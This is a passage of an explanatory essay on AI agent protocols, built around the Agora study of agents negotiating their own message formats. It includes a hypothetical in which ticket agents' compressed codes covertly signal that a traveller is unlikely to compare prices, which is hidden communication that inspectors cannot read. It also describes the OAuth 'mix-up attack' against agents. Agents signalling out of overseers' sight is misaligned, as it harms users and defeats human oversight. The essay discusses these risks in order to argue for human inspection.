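In principle, protocols can be replaced. A convention in Lewis's sense always has an alternative that would have worked, and the ARPANET replaced its protocol in a day. MCP was less than two years old when its maintainers changed how every server handles requests, and IBM gave up its own protocol for A2A within months.

An agent that books train tickets next year will have to use IP, TLS and HTTP, because the rail company does. The newer layers are easier to replace, since less software depends on them. AI could speed up changes at every level by rewriting old software. If a handful of companies run most of the world's agents, they could also adopt a new protocol at nearly the same time, much as the hosting companies did with IPv6. Neither would help with an old factory machine that nobody can update, or give its owner a reason to pay for a new one.

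The agreement that everyone has to share can also change. Huston argues that unique addresses matter less than they did, because devices share them and one address can serve a great many websites. Programs now find services mostly by name. If that continues, the internet may never finish moving to IPv6, and the shared system of names may become essential. AI-run systems would then depend on a fixed agreement about names, rather than the one about addresses that IPv6's designers set out to save.

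### Whether people have to write them

Language models could already write simple protocols in 2024. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system in which agents use ordinary language for rare requests and agree on a fixed format for common ones.

In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. At first they wrote to each other in English, which cost an average of 2 cents an exchange because a model had to write and read every message. Then they negotiated a protocol in which the tour agent would send a place and a date, and the weather agent would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent wrote a short program to handle its side, and after that neither needed a model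 to send or read a forecast. The negotiation and programming cost 4.3 cents, so the protocol had paid for itself by the third forecast.

The agents stored their agreement as a plain-text "protocol document". They identified it by its hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. An agent that receives an unfamiliar hash can download the document, confirm that it matches the hash, and either answer with a model or write its own program. Two agents that have never interacted can therefore use a protocol that others worked out.

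Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents, of which 85 acted for users and 15 provided services such as taxis and hotel bookings. A thousand requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. In one case, a restaurant's agent called a delivery service, whose agent checked the traffic with a third agent, and no agent had information about the whole chain.

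The agents still relied on much that people had made. Agora sends its messages over HTTPS (HTTP with TLS encryption) and in JSON, the format that *Liquid Interfaces* also requires. The researchers gave the agents one another's addresses and told them which services were connected. They also recommended human-written standards and programs for the most frequent traffic. A weather report with three fields is also much simpler than a payment system, where a careless rule can lose money.

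Later projects developed the idea in different directions. The Agent Network Protocol, described in a 2025 white paper, includes a layer in which agents negotiate the protocol they will use next. *Liquid Interfaces* (2026) proposes discarding the agreement after each job, while Agora keeps it. The survey *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes Agora as letting agents move gradually from free conversation to fully specified exchanges. Companies have mostly adopted MCP and A2A instead, both designed by people, though A2A also lets agents settle some details, such as which version of the protocol to use.

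The claim that people must write the protocols is nevertheless the weakest of the three. Agora's agents ran on models that are now far out of date, and current ones could surely draft something much more complicated. In the sepsis experiment, the project-manager agent wrote the safety specification, although people had told it to. Some conventions have no author. Lewis asked how language could rest on convention when people would seem to need a language to agree on one, and he answered that a convention can grow out of precedent, as the one in Oberlin did.

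Even if agents are good at writing rules, people still have to decide whom the rules should favour and who should have a say in them. For example, a rule for train ticket sales could either require agents to reveal the highest price their users would accept or forbid them from doing so. Both versions would work technically, but rail companies would do better if agents had to reveal the price, and travellers would do better if they couldn't. If only the rail companies' agents helped write the rule, travellers would have no say in it.

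### Protocols that people can't read

Agora's protocol documents are in plain text, so a person can read them. But agents have a reason to shorten their messages, since shorter ones cost less. Suppose the ticket agents come to exchange strings such as "7Q,3,1". The 3 might stand for second class, or it might be a signal to the seller that this traveller rarely looks for a cheaper train. An inspector with a complete record of the messages couldn't tell which, and the traveller would know only that she seemed to pay more than her friends.

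People could ask an AI to explain the code, but then somebody has to check the explanation. One way would be to have another company's model work out the rules from half of the messages and predict how the agents will respond to the other half. If the predictions fail, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Even if they succeed, it may have missed a rule that rarely applies.

A published, readable standard gives powers to people who had no part in writing it. A small rail company can read MCP's specification and build a server that works with every major assistant, without asking permission. Huawei did much the same on a larger scale when it built its own MCP and A2A software to run on Chinese processors. A customer unhappy with one supplier can move to another that follows the same standard. APNIC can measure the spread of IPv6 from outside, by placing a small test in online advertisements,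 because the published standard specifies how an IPv6 connection should behave.

Outsiders can also find design mistakes. An agent that signs in to many services may be tricked into sending one service's login code to another, which can then use it. Security researchers had described this "mix-up attack" in OAuth, the public standard for granting access that MCP uses. MCP's July revision fixed the flaw by making the agent's software check which service issued each reply. A private login scheme invented by agents could have had the same flaw, and attackers would have been the people most likely to study it closely.

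A readable protocol can show what an agent did, but not why. For example, a record of MCP requests can show that an agent booked a traveller on a €78 train when there was one for €64. The traveller can then make a specific complaint, and someone other than the agent's owner can investigate it.

Agents could let people inspect their private protocols and still keep most of the savings. They would publish each protocol document, and a simple program would reject any message that didn't fit it. As with Lean, people could then leave much of the machines' work unread if they could read and trust the small program that checked it. The program could confirm that a field contains a number from 1 to 3, but not that the agents use the number only for the class of seat, so somebody would still have to compare what travellers paid.
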